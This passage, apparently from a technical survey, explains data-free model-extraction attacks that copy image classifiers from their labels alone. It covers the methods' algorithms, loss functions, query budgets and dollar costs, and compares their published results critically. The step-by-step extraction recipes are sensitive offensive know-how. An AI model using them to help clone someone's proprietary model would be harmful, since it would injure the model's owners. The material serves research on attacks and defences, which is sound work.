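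MAZE had a budget of 30 million queries for each victim. The public-picture attack sent only the 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures from one standard collection, yet it did better than MAZE on traffic signs. The clothing result also reflects a poor choice of public pictures, since the attack used handwritten digits as queries.

Truong and colleagues could not reproduce MAZE's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10. They reimplemented the attack from its description, after its authors declined to share their code, and reached only 45.6%. They attacked a different victim network and used 20 million queries instead of 30 million, but those differences seem too small to explain a gap of 44 points. Sanyal and colleagues' comparison table lists 45.60% as MAZE's accuracy, which is the result of the failed reproduction and not the original figure.

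The attack needs far fewer queries if the attacker has a few real pictures. Kariyappa and colleagues used 100 examples from the victim's training set to train the generator to make pictures that also resembled those examples. The number of queries needed to reach 90% of the victim's accuracy fell from 30 million to 10 million on CIFAR-10 and from 30 million to 1.25 million on traffic signs.

Without real pictures, the generator starts with random weights and produces noise. Thesia and Suthar call this the "cold start" problem and argue that the estimated gradients are close to zero on such inputs, which wastes thousands of queries. That loss is minor in a budget of 20 million queries but would use up much of a small budget. Generators are still central to data-free extraction, according to Wang and Luan's 2026 survey.

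### Why labels break the estimate

All this relies on the victim's output changing a little when the picture changes a little. Probabilities do this, but a label changes only when the picture crosses the decision boundary.

If a picture lies 0.1 from the nearest boundary and the probe step is 0.001, no probe can reach the boundary. The victim returns "wolf" for the picture and all ten probes, so the eleven queries give the attacker only one label, and the victim's measured contribution to the gradient is exactly zero. The loss may still change slightly because the clone's output changes, but the attacker could have computed that change from the clone's weights without a query.

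If the picture lies within 0.001 of the boundary, a probe may cross it and make the estimate enormous. Suppose the clone assigns probability 0.62 to wolf and 0.35 to husky. When the victim's label changes from "wolf" to "husky", the cross-entropy loss jumps from 0.48 to 1.05. Dividing the difference by 0.001 and multiplying by 3,072 gives a slope of about 1.8 million, which depends mostly on the step size the attacker chose.

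Longer probes don't solve the problem. A random step in 3,072 dimensions runs mostly alongside the boundary, and typically only about 1/55 of its length points towards or away from it. To have even a one-in-six chance of crossing a flat boundary 0.1 away, a probe would have to be about 5.5 long. That would change a typical colour value by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the attacker would be comparing two visibly different pictures and would learn little about the slope at the first.

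Kariyappa and colleagues recognised this. They called returning only labels a natural defence against MAZE, and said it would make the attack harder but perhaps not impossible. *CaBaGe* (2024), which presents a later generator attack, also notes that DFME performs worse when the victim returns only labels.

### Measuring distance instead of confidence

Tiny changes to an input reveal something if the attacker first moves the input to the decision boundary. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) uses this to replace the missing scores with distances to the boundary. The less a wolf picture has to change before the victim labels it "husky", the higher its husky score should be.

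To find the distance from a picture x to the husky region, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Take a picture that the victim labels "husky" and run a binary search along the line between it and x, which gives a point on the boundary.
2. Query 200 tiny random steps u from that point. Count a step as +1 if the victim answers "husky" and −1 otherwise, multiply each u by its sign and average the results. The average points roughly straight across the boundary.
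3. Move a short way into the husky region in that direction, then run another binary search back towards x. The new boundary point is usually closer to x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the distance stops falling or the queries run out.

Suppose x is at (0, 0), the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1, and the first search finds the boundary point (1, 1), which is 1.41 from x. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is (1, 0). Moving 0.5 in this direction leads to (1.5, 1), and the line from there back to x crosses the boundary at (1, 0.67), which is 1.20 from x. The next round reduces the distance to 1.09, and further rounds bring it closer to 1, the true distance from x to the boundary.

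Wang then turns the distances into a soft label. If r_n is the distance to class n and S is the sum of 1/r_n over all the other classes, the artificial logits are

a_n = (1/r_n) / S² for the other classes, and 1/S for the picture's own class

If the distances are 2 to husky and 5 to cat, S is 0.7, and the logits for wolf, husky and cat are 1.43, 1.02 and 0.41. Wang divides the logits by a temperature of 0.3, which sharpens the differences. The softmax then gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.03.

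These labels work well on real pictures. Wang trained a small network to 77.28% accuracy using the CIFAR-10 training set and its true labels. Adding the victim's real probabilities raised accuracy to 77.81%, and adding the distance-based labels instead raised it to 78.30%. Soft labels made from random distances gave 77.04%, so the measured distances were informative, though the differences are small.

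### Four thousand million queries

The attacker in the data-free version, ZSDB3KD, also has to make the pictures. Wang assumes that a victim's training pictures lie farther from its decision boundary than noise does. The attacker starts with noise, finds the nearest boundary point, estimates the direction across the boundary and moves the picture the opposite way. When the victim is a digit classifier, repeating these steps enough times produces recognisable digits. Wang moves pictures away from the boundary, unlike attacks that search for queries near it, to make them resemble real data.

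For CIFAR-10, Wang made 8,000 pictures for each of ten classes, moved each picture up to 100 times, and allowed 5,000 queries per search. One search per picture would take 400 million queries. Sanyal and colleagues put the total at 4 billion without showing the calculation. That is 50,000 queries per picture, close to the 45,000 needed for one full search towards each of the nine other classes. If every move also used 5,000 queries, the moves alone would take 40 billion, so the published total is best read as a rough figure. At $0.0001 per query, 4 billion queries would cost $400,000.

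Even with that many queries, the clones are much less accurate than their victims on CIFAR-10. Sanyal and colleagues list an accuracy of 50.18% for the clone and 93.65% for the victim. Wang's own experiment used a weaker victim, with 79.30% accuracy, and the clone reached 59.46%. The attack did better on simpler tasks. The clone reached 96.54% on handwritten digits, where the victim scored 99.33%, and 72.31% on clothing, where the victim scored 91.63%.

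The synthetic images seem to be the main weakness, because the same small network reached 78.30% when Wang applied distance-based labels to real images. Moving the synthetic images away from the boundary still helped a lot, since plain noise gave only 13.53%.

Many of the queries may also have been unnecessary. On real pictures, Wang got 77.92% from the binary search alone, which took around 100 queries per picture, so refining the distances added less than half a percentage point. At that rate, labelling 80,000 pictures would take about 8 million queries, and the attacker would still need more to move the pictures.

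### DaST and its label-only version

In *DaST*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a generator and a clone against each other without real pictures, and one version of their attack used only labels. They wanted the clone for making adversarial examples, so its accuracy mattered less to them. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) credits two later attacks, MAZE and DFME, with the first solutions to data-free extraction.

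The clone in DaST learns to match the victim's answers, and the generator learns to produce pictures on which the two differ. With no real pictures to imitate, such a generator can settle on a narrow range of pictures that all get the same few labels, and the clone then learns nothing about the other classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the generator a separate branch for each class and added a second term to its loss:

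L_G = e^(−d) + 0.2 · H(n, C(G(z, n)))

The distance d measures how much the victim and clone disagree, so the first term falls as their disagreement grows. The second term is the cross-entropy between the class n the attacker asked for and the clone's output. It ought to use the victim's output, but the attacker cannot compute gradients through the victim, so Zhou and colleagues used the clone's output instead. Thesia and Suthar group DaST with attacks that use zeroth-order estimates, although DaST's published method contains no probing step.

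The table gives the clones' accuracy and how often their adversarial examples fooled the victim. Zhou and colleagues made these examples with the basic iterative method, which alters a picture in many small steps. For comparison, they trained a model on the victim's training pictures.

| Victim | Accuracy, labels | Accuracy, probabilities | Fooled, labels | Fooled, probabilities | Fooled, victim's training pictures |
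|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 83.95% | 97.82% | 64.61% | 96.36% | 85.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.35% | 25.15% | 28.42% | 59.71% | 59.18% |
| Digits on Microsoft Azure | 90.75% | 79.35% | 98.35% | 96.42% | 66.25% |

On CIFAR-10, neither clone could replace the victim. The one trained on probabilities classified about a quarter of the pictures correctly, but its adversarial examples were as effective as those from a model trained on the victim's own data. Papernot and colleagues had found the same with their inaccurate digit clones. Switching to a clone from the same family of networks as the victim raised the attack's success rate from 59.71% to 93.13%, while another design lowered it to 31.70%.

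The Azure result is weak evidence that labels can be better than probabilities, because the victim was an example model from a tutorial, with an accuracy of only 91.93%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the clone trained on probabilities overfitted to this very simple model. The success rate also took longer to level off with labels, at about 20 million queries compared with about 2 million with probabilities.

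DaST's label-only clone was hardly better than guessing on CIFAR-10, but DaST removed the need for probes by using the clone in place of the victim to train the generator. Sanyal and colleagues later took the generator's gradients from the clone too. They needed 8 million queries, compared with the 4 billion they had counted for ZSDB3KD.

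## Training the query generator through the clone

DFMS-HL, the attack by Sanyal and colleagues, leaves the victim out of the generator's loss because labels alone give no usable gradient through the victim. The loss depends on the clone and a third network, both of which run on the attacker's computer. The attacker queries the victim only for labels to train the clone.

### DFMS-HL step by step

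The attacker begins with a set of starting pictures. These can be public photographs of things the victim does not classify, or computer drawings of overlapping triangles, rectangles and ellipses on a plain background. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Train a generator G and a discriminator D on the starting pictures as an ordinary GAN. This takes no queries.
2. Send the victim 50,000 pictures, some generated and some from the starting set, and train a first clone on the labels.
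3. Keep this clone fixed and train the generator further, so that its pictures spread more evenly over the victim's classes. This takes no queries either.
4. Send 50,000 pictures from the improved generator to the victim and train a new clone from scratch.
5. Alternate between one update of the generator and discriminator and one update of the clone on freshly labelled pictures, until the query budget runs out.

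The clone's loss is the usual cross-entropy against the victim's label. The generator's loss has two parts. The first is the adversarial loss of a GAN. The discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that a picture x came from the starting set, and the generator minimises the average of

log(1 − D(G(z)))

over random inputs z. If the discriminator gives a generated picture a probability of 0.1, the loss is −0.11, and at 0.8 it is −1.61. The generator therefore improves by making pictures that resemble the starting set. When Sanyal and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, the pictures degenerated, and the accuracy of a clone of a small CIFAR-10 victim fell from 67.03% to 57.06%.

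The second part is the *class-diversity loss*. Let α_j be the clone's probability for class j, averaged over a batch of generated pictures. The loss is

L_div = α₁ log α₁ + … + α_K log α_K

and the generator minimises the adversarial loss plus λ · L_div, with λ set to 500 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. If the averages for wolf, husky and cat are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), L_div is −0.64. If they are equal, it is −1.10, the lowest possible value for three classes. Because the loss depends only on the averages, a batch with one obvious picture of each class scores the same as a batch of pictures that leave the clone completely undecided.

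As in DaST, the loss uses the clone's output in place of the victim's. This works only after the clone has learned something about the victim, so the attack trains a first clone before using it to guide the generator.

### Why labels make class balance more important

Suppose a ten-class victim labels only 1% of the generated pictures "cat", or two or three in a batch of 256. If it returned probability vectors, all 256 would include a score for cat, and the clone could learn which of the other pictures look slightly like cats. With labels alone, the clone learns nothing about cats from the other pictures except that the victim did not label them "cat".

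The clone's gradient makes this worse. For the cat logit, the gradient is q − y, where q is the clone's probability for cat and y is zero for every picture with another label. For those pictures the gradient is q, which is always positive, so training on each one lowers the clone's cat score. A clone that never predicts cat is wrong on only 1% of its training pictures, but on a test set with equal numbers of each class, never predicting cat lowers its accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

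Sanyal and colleagues found that their GAN initially made very few pictures in three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Adding the class-diversity loss raised the clone's accuracy by about six points. The loss is less useful for a class that the victim has never returned, because the clone has no examples of that class and scores it almost arbitrarily. At the start, greyscale drawings produced a more even spread of labels than coloured ones, so the first clone was more accurate (44.57% compared with 37.31%).

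### What the starting pictures contribute

For CIFAR-10, the attack uses 50,000 queries for each of the two initial clones and 8 million in the alternating phase, a total of 8.1 million. At $0.0001 per query, that would cost $810. The query budget for CIFAR-100 is about 10 million.

The victim in the next table is a ResNet-34 with 95.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the clone is a smaller ResNet-18 that received only labels from the victim. One caption lists the victim as a ResNet-18 for the house numbers, faces and ImageNet subsets, but the drawn-shape result beside those results is the one for the ResNet-34.

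| Starting pictures | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.83% |
| 10 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.53% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 85.82% |
| Imagenette, ten classes of ImageNet | 90.06% |
| 40 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 | 92.06% |
| TinyImageNet | 92.26% |

Photographs of house numbers, faces and the ten CIFAR-100 classes improved on drawings by at most about one point, and against a ResNet-18 victim the ten classes did worse than drawings, at 83.37% compared with 85.92%. More varied collections produced larger gains. The 40 classes include furniture, flowers, trees and food containers, but none of CIFAR-10's animals or vehicles. These photographs are unrelated to CIFAR-10 only in subject. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so their pictures are alike in size, sharpness and framing.

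The generator adds a good deal to these photographs. On a smaller victim with 82.5% accuracy, Sanyal and colleagues report that a Knockoff Nets clone reached 65.70% with photographs from the 40 classes and 46.60% with those from the ten. DFMS-HL reached 76.02% and 71.36% from labels alone, while the Knockoff Nets clones learned from full probability vectors. DFMS-HL could also send the victim far more distinct images, since each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training photographs.

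With more classes, the starting pictures matter much more. On a CIFAR-100 victim with 78.52% accuracy, the clone reached 43.56% with drawn shapes (55% of the victim's accuracy) and 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs (93%).

### How strict "data-free" should be

The two CIFAR-100 results, which are 29 points apart, both come from an attack that its authors call data-free. Later researchers have defined the term more strictly. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, by Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, argues that even using the drawn shapes violates the "truly data-free setting". *CaBaGe* assumes an attacker who knows only the format of the victim's inputs and has no comparable data for training or evaluation.

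The objection to drawings matters little in practice, because anyone can generate 50,000 of them with a short program. A suitable collection of photographs, however, may not exist for medical scans or factory sensors. Results with drawings are therefore a better guide than results with photographs to what an attacker could do against an unusual victim, though the reverse is true for everyday objects.

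The restriction on evaluation data is harder to satisfy. In one comparison, drawings with large shapes gave a clone with 80.34% accuracy, small shapes gave 56.30%, and a mixture gave 85.92%. Sanyal and colleagues could see these differences because they measured each clone on CIFAR-10 test pictures. The clone's design made a similar difference. With the ten CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy ranged from 62.64% for a cut-down AlexNet to 84.50% for GoogLeNet. An attacker with no test pictures can copy the published settings but cannot check that they suit a new victim.

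### A second clone in place of the victim

DFMS-HL generates varied images, but its loss doesn't favour images that the clone gets wrong. The disagreement objective of MAZE and DFME does, but computing its gradient requires differentiating through the victim. The attacker can't replace the victim with the clone in this objective, because the disagreement would always be zero.

Beetham and colleagues therefore train two clones, C₁ and C₂, and reward the generator for pictures on which they differ. Both clones learn from the same labelled pictures, so the second one takes no extra queries. The reasoning rests on the triangle inequality. For a picture x and a victim V,

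‖C₁(x) − C₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖C₁(x) − V(x)‖ + ‖C₂(x) − V(x)‖

where the bars denote a distance, here the sum of absolute differences. Suppose the clones output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). They are 0.8 apart, so whatever the victim's output is, at least one of them is 0.4 or more away from it. If the victim's label is "wolf", or (1, 0, 0), the distances are 0.6 and 1.4. Training on that label corrects the second clone more than the first.

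The inequality guarantees only a minimum error, which is weaker than Beetham and colleagues' claim that increasing the left-hand side ensures that one of the clones is moving away from the victim. In the example, the left side could rise from 0.8 to 1.0 while the right side fell from 2.0 to 1.5. The inequality also does not help with pictures on which both clones confidently give the same wrong answer. The distance between the clones is then zero, so the generator is not rewarded for making such pictures.

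In practice, using a second clone still works better than probing the victim. Beetham and colleagues compared each method's gradient with the true one, which they could compute because they owned the victim. When the victim returned only labels, the gradient from two clones was closer to the true one than DFME's estimate was, for both generated and real pictures. The two-clone attack also saves queries, because it doesn't need the two extra batches that DFME uses to improve the generator for every five it uses to train the clone.

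The next table gives clone accuracy when the victim returns only labels. The query budget was 2 million for the first four victims and 20 million for the two CIFAR victims. DFME was designed for victims that return probabilities, so the team gave it a different loss for labels, which raised its clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.35% to 68.40%.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | DFME | Two clones |
|---|---|---|---|
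| MNIST digits | 99.66% | 97.85% | 99.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 93.84% | 48.91% | 80.53% |
| Traffic signs | 97.21% | 85.69% | 93.20% |
| SVHN house numbers | 96.20% | 93.87% | 95.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 68.40% | 78.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 6.91% | 9.77% |

Training with two clones did not beat DFMS-HL on CIFAR-10. When the team ran DFMS-HL against the same victim, it reached 79.61% accuracy, about five points below what Sanyal and colleagues had reported for a similar network. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 85.06%. The team started from the finished DFMS-HL clone, added a second clone and a new generator, and trained them with another million queries.

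The CIFAR-100 clone was almost useless when the victim returned only labels, although it reached 45.32% when the victim returned probabilities. The generator has no class-diversity loss, and it underrepresented the same difficult classes across runs. This fits the argument that class imbalance does more damage in the label-only setting.

Beetham and colleagues also tried the attack without knowing how many classes the victim had. They started the clone's last layer with one output for each class seen so far and added another whenever the victim returned a new label. On CIFAR-10 the clone reached 74.95% accuracy, about four points lower than when the attacker knew the number of classes. *CaBaGe* later presented this setting as new.

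DFMS-HL clones were more useful for making adversarial examples than their accuracy suggests. Examples made with a DFMS-HL clone fooled the CIFAR-10 victim 72.40% of the time, with alterations of at most 3/255 of the colour range. The rate was 62.21% for the two-clone attack and 55.01% for an independent model trained on the victim's own data. Beetham and colleagues attribute the advantage over the independent model to the millions of queries, which bring the clone's gradients closer to the victim's.

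### DisGUIDE

Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, combined two clones with the class-diversity loss. The clones start from different random weights and train on the same batches. Their disagreement is the standard deviation of their probabilities for each class, averaged over classes and pictures. With two clones, the standard deviation is proportional to the absolute difference between their probabilities. The generator maximises the disagreement and minimises the class-diversity loss, without a discriminator or starting pictures.

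The attack also reuses the labels it collects. It stores up to a million labelled pictures, and after each new batch the clones train on three batches drawn from the store, so a typical picture contributes to about four updates. At the end, the attacker averages the two clones' probabilities to get one prediction. On CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy only slightly, to 87.93% from an average of 87.33% for the separate clones.

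| Victim | Queries | DFMS-HL, drawn shapes | DisGUIDE | DFMS-HL, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 million | 84.51% | 87.93% ± 1.74 | 92.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 million | 43.56% | 62.04% ± 1.03 | 72.83% |

The DisGUIDE figures are averages of five runs with 95% confidence intervals. DisGUIDE needed only about 4 million queries to match DFMS-HL with drawn shapes on either victim. Rosenthal and colleagues compare their results only with that version of DFMS-HL, which is the right comparison for an attacker without photographs. DFMS-HL with photographs is still four points ahead of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 and almost eleven on CIFAR-100. DisGUIDE's way of training the generator closed roughly half of the gap between drawn shapes and photographs on CIFAR-10 and nearly two-thirds on CIFAR-100.

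DisGUIDE's clone of the CIFAR-100 victim is more than 50 points more accurate than the one in *Dual Student Networks*, with half as many queries. Class balance is the most obvious explanation, but the attacks also differ in their training schedules and how they reuse old answers. DisGUIDE also converts an eighth of its generated pictures to greyscale, an idea taken from DFMS-HL. The victim and clone in its main CIFAR-100 experiment had the same design, and the clone's accuracy fell to 58.72% when the victim was a larger ResNet-34.

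*CaBaGe*, from the same group, takes class balance further. It trains several generators and makes more pictures than it needs. It then sends an equal number from each class, as judged by the clones, choosing the pictures on which the clones disagree most. It also balances its store of old answers by class. With budgets like DisGUIDE's, this improved label-only accuracy by 1.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.73 on CIFAR-100, so the benefit was again larger with more classes.

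### When to stop

The two-clone approach is still a standard reference. *FlowGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for intrusion detectors in energy systems, uses MAZE and DisGUIDE as its examples of data-free attacks. But the clone's accuracy may depend on when the attack ends, and an attacker with no real test images can't tell when accuracy is high. When Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) ran DisGUIDE against a CIFAR-10 victim in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, the clone's accuracy fluctuated during the attack. It was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million.

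They attribute the swings to the generator, because each update changes the kind of image the clones train on. Rosenthal and colleagues saw much less fluctuation. Their clones' best accuracy during a CIFAR-10 run averaged 88.94%, only one point above the final result. They reduce the clones' learning rate after 40% and 80% of the budget, which may help the clones settle by the end. An attacker who has to stop early would lose that benefit.

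Nguyen and colleagues propose an attack called MetaDFME, which keeps a slowly changing generator with weights θ. In each round, the attacker copies it, adapts the copy for a few steps to the current clones, and uses the copy to make queries. The slow generator then moves only part of the way towards the copy's weights θ̂:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ)

If one weight is 1.0 in the slow generator and 1.4 in the copy, an ε of 0.1 moves the slow generator's weight to 1.04. Successive copies therefore start from nearly the same weights and make more similar pictures. Nguyen and colleagues report steadier accuracy and gains of up to 10.3 points over DisGUIDE in the same set-up.

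### Copying resistance to adversarial examples

Owners can protect a classifier against adversarial examples by training it on them, but this takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes DFHL-RS, an attack designed to copy this resistance along with the classifier. It uses only the classifier's labels and no real pictures.

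The experiments measure *clean accuracy* on ordinary test pictures and *robust accuracy* on the same pictures after an attacker has altered them by up to 8/255 of the colour range. AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, makes the alterations. A robust classifier's decision boundary lies farther from ordinary pictures, so a small alteration is less likely to cross it. A clone that reproduces the position of that boundary gains the same protection.

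The attack has 300 rounds, each with two stages. In the first stage, the attacker picks random classes and adjusts the generator and its random inputs for ten steps so that the current clone tends to assign the generated pictures to those classes. A class-diversity loss keeps the batch balanced across classes. The attacker adds the 256 pictures to a permanent store, without querying the victim during this stage. In the second stage, the attacker draws pictures from the store, distorts them with rotations, crops and noise, and moves them towards the clone's decision boundary. The victim labels the results, and the clone trains on them.

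Yuan and colleagues call the altered pictures *high-entropy examples*. The attacker makes them by repeating the update

x ← x + 0.03 · sign(∇H(C(x)))

ten times, where H is the entropy of the clone's probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. An earlier method, *uncertain examples*, pulls the clone's output towards equal probabilities for all classes. Yuan and colleagues found that this gathers the queries where all the classes meet, while high-entropy examples spread along the boundaries between pairs of classes.

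The reason is not obvious, because entropy is also greatest when all the probabilities are equal. The published formula for uncertain examples minimises log K − H(C(x)), which is the same as maximising entropy. The results make more sense if the experiments computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction, as standard software does.

Suppose the clone outputs (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) for wolf, husky and cat. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits is (−0.13, 0.09, 0.04), which mainly shifts the picture from wolf to husky and leads to the nearby boundary between them. Reversing the divergence gives (−0.27, −0.06, 0.32), which mainly pushes the picture towards cat, the class it resembles least, and leads to the point where all three classes meet.

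Yuan and colleagues also removed the earlier method's limit on how much a picture could be altered. In a test with real proxy pictures, restoring the limit lowered the clone's robust accuracy from 18.98% to 15.90%, while going back to the old objective lowered it only to 18.26%. Most of the gain in robustness therefore came from removing the limit.

This table compares ways of using the same kind of synthetic pictures to copy a CIFAR-10 victim:

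| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| Clone trained adversarially on the victim's labels | 36.15% | 11.43% |
| Clone trained on labelled adversarial examples | 67.78% | 27.89% |
| Clone trained on labelled uncertain examples | 74.24% | 34.41% |
| Clone trained on labelled high-entropy examples | 77.86% | 39.51% |

The best clone is 4.71 points below its victim in clean accuracy and 8.40 points below in robust accuracy. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a model robust, probably does poorly because it keeps a picture's old label after altering the picture. A synthetic picture may lie so close to the victim's decision boundary that the victim would label the altered version differently. In the other three attacks, the victim labels the altered picture.

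These are the smallest losses among the six CIFAR-10 victims that Yuan and colleagues attacked, one for each combination of two network designs and three kinds of robust training. The clones' clean accuracy was 4.71 to 13.34 points below the victims', and their robust accuracy was 8.40 to 18.50 points below. On CIFAR-100, the clone reached 51.94% clean accuracy and 19.30% robust accuracy, compared with the victim's 56.76% and 26.84%.

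A robust clone is also more useful for attacking a robust victim. Adversarial examples with alterations of up to 8/255 fooled the victim 24.59% of the time when made with a DFHL-RS clone, compared with 14.52% when made with a DFMS-HL clone. An attacker with the victim's own weights succeeded 31.25% of the time.

Queries are the main cost. Each round sends 500 batches of 256 pictures, so 300 rounds use 38.4 million queries, or $3,840 at $0.0001 each. The store holds only 76,800 generated pictures at the end, so the attacker queries about 500 altered versions of each. CIFAR-100 needed batches twice as large, which doubles the total to 76.8 million queries. According to Yuan and colleagues, halving the CIFAR-10 budget by halving the batch size lowered clean accuracy by about two points and robust accuracy by about three. Halving the number of rounds instead lowered them by 4.05 and 4.78 points.

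## Data-free copying with tens of thousands of queries

The data-free attacks described so far need millions of queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier from its labels. A few other data-free attacks aim for far fewer. *IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) allowed 250,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 25,000 for handwritten digits. *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported CIFAR-10 results after 60,000 queries, using an attack that later papers call DFTA. QEDG, or Query Efficient Data Generation (Pei and colleagues, AAAI 2025), used 30,000, which would cost $3 at $0.0001 per query, compared with $810 for DFMS-HL.

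### A fresh generator in every round

Attacks that pit the generator against the clone make poor use of a small query budget. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tracked DaST, the generator's and clone's losses swung sharply and the clone's accuracy stayed around 10%. With DFME, the clone's loss stayed close to zero while its accuracy remained low. The clone already matched the victim on the generated pictures, so it learned almost nothing from more pictures of the same kind.

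IDEAL drops the competition. Each round has three steps:

1. Start a new generator with random weights.
2. Choose a random class for each picture and train the generator for five steps, so that the clone assigns the pictures to those classes. The clone's weights stay fixed, and this takes no queries.
3. Send 250 generated pictures to the victim and train the clone on the labels.

If y is the one-hot vector for the chosen class, the generator's loss is

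L_G = H(y, C(G(z))) + (5/K) · L_div

where H is the cross-entropy and L_div is the same class-diversity loss as in DFMS-HL. Each picture uses one query, so a budget of 250,000 covers 1,000 rounds.

The generator must take only a few steps per round because it is trained using only the clone. With too many steps, its images fit the clone's peculiarities and reveal little about the victim. Starting with a new generator each round also helps. When Zhang, Chen and Lyu kept the same generator throughout, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.82% to 55.32%. Removing the class-diversity loss instead reduced it to 62.68%.

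DFTA follows the same plan with ten generator steps per round and two main changes. It smooths the generator's target labels, so a target might be (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) instead of (0, 1, 0). The loss is then lowest when the clone gives the target class a high probability, but below 1. DFTA also counts a picture twice when training the clone if clone and victim disagree on it, because the picture probably lies between their decision boundaries.

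The attack gives the same extra weight to a picture if an adversarially altered copy of it gets the same label from both models. Checking this requires a second query to the victim, with the altered copy. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge the extra query but count 256 queries per round, one for each picture in the batch, so it is unclear whether their published budgets include the second queries. Leaving out this check only lowered the rate at which the clone's adversarial examples fooled a CIFAR-10 victim from 99.26% to 97.34%.

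### Why confident pictures waste queries

IDEAL trains its generator to make pictures that the clone classifies confidently, so Pei and colleagues' objection to confident queries applies to it. Suppose the clone gives a picture a probability of 0.99 for one of ten classes and splits the rest evenly. If the victim's labels follow those probabilities, 30,000 such queries provide about 3,400 bits of information. The same number of queries would provide 30,000 bits if the clone split the probability evenly between two classes, and about 100,000 bits if it did so among all ten.

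The assumption about the probabilities favors this argument. A clone trained on only a few thousand labels can be confidently wrong, particularly about pictures a generator has just tailored to it, and a label that corrects such a mistake is very informative. The argument becomes stronger as the clone improves.

QEDG changes the generator's goal in two ways and then gets more training pictures out of each label.

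The generator's main loss pushes the clone's class scores for each picture towards equality. With three classes, the loss is high for scores of (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and close to its minimum for (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). This moves the pictures from the interior of a class to the clone's decision boundary.

The second change is the diversity loss, which keeps the pictures from gathering where all the classes meet.

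Finally, the attacker flips or rotates some of the labelled pictures and trains the clone on these copies with their original labels, without sending them to the victim. Pei and colleagues call this query-free sample augmentation. DFHL-RS, by contrast, queries the victim for a new label each time it alters a stored picture.

The victim might not give a flipped or rotated picture the label reused from the original. A flipped frog is usually still a frog, but a rotated 6 can become a 9, and a mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right". Even with ordinary objects, a flip can move a picture across the decision boundary if it was already close, and QEDG's generator aims for pictures near the boundary. The attack limits wrong labels by reusing them only for pictures on which the clone and the victim agree.

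One of IDEAL's experiments seems to contradict QEDG's approach, but it is consistent with QEDG's need for a diversity loss. When Zhang, Chen and Lyu removed the part of the loss that rewards confidently classified pictures, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.68%. Only the class-diversity loss remained, and a batch of pictures can minimise that even if the classifier is completely undecided about all of them, so nothing kept the pictures different from one another. The result is evidence that uncertain pictures are useless without variety.

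A later attack provides better evidence that sending difficult pictures helps. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *KOEnsAttack*, train two clones and alter each generated picture in small steps until the clones disagree about it. They measured how often adversarial examples made the victim give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the basic version succeeded 49.00% of the time. Adding only the step that makes pictures more difficult raised this to 93.74%. But the attack uses 2 to 4 million queries, depending on the victim, so it does not show that 30,000 are enough.

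### Results that other teams could not match

Pei and colleagues compared QEDG with their own runs of earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column gives results from the earlier attacks' original papers, which usually used more queries.

| Attack | Queries in the comparison | Clone accuracy | Accuracy in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEDG | 30,000 | 43.86% | 43.86% |
| DFTA | 50,000 | 39.45% | 61.9% with 60,000 queries |
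| IDEAL | 50,000 | 33.88% | 68.82% with 250,000 |
| DFME | 250,000 | 12.35% | 88.1% with 20 million and full probability vectors |
| DFHL-RS | 1 million | 34.82% | 77.86% with 38.4 million |

In this comparison, QEDG is the most accurate and uses the fewest queries. Pei and colleagues report that it also did better with fewer queries on the other four datasets and against a classifier on Microsoft's commercial Azure Custom Vision service.

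The low figures for DFME and DFHL-RS are unsurprising, since both were designed for tens of millions of queries. The DFTA result is harder to explain, because the DFTA paper reports an accuracy 22 points higher with only 10,000 more queries. QEDG leads DFTA by about four points, so which attack looks better depends on which DFTA result one believes. If the DFTA paper's figure is right, DFTA makes a much more accurate clone for $6 than QEDG does for $3.

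DFME's results vary in the same way. Zhang, Chen and Lyu also ran it with 250,000 queries and only labels, and their clone reached 37.91% accuracy, three times the figure in Pei and colleagues' test. Differences in the victim, the clone's design or the training settings could produce such gaps. Such gaps are more likely with a small budget, because an attack that starts slowly may have made no progress when the queries run out.

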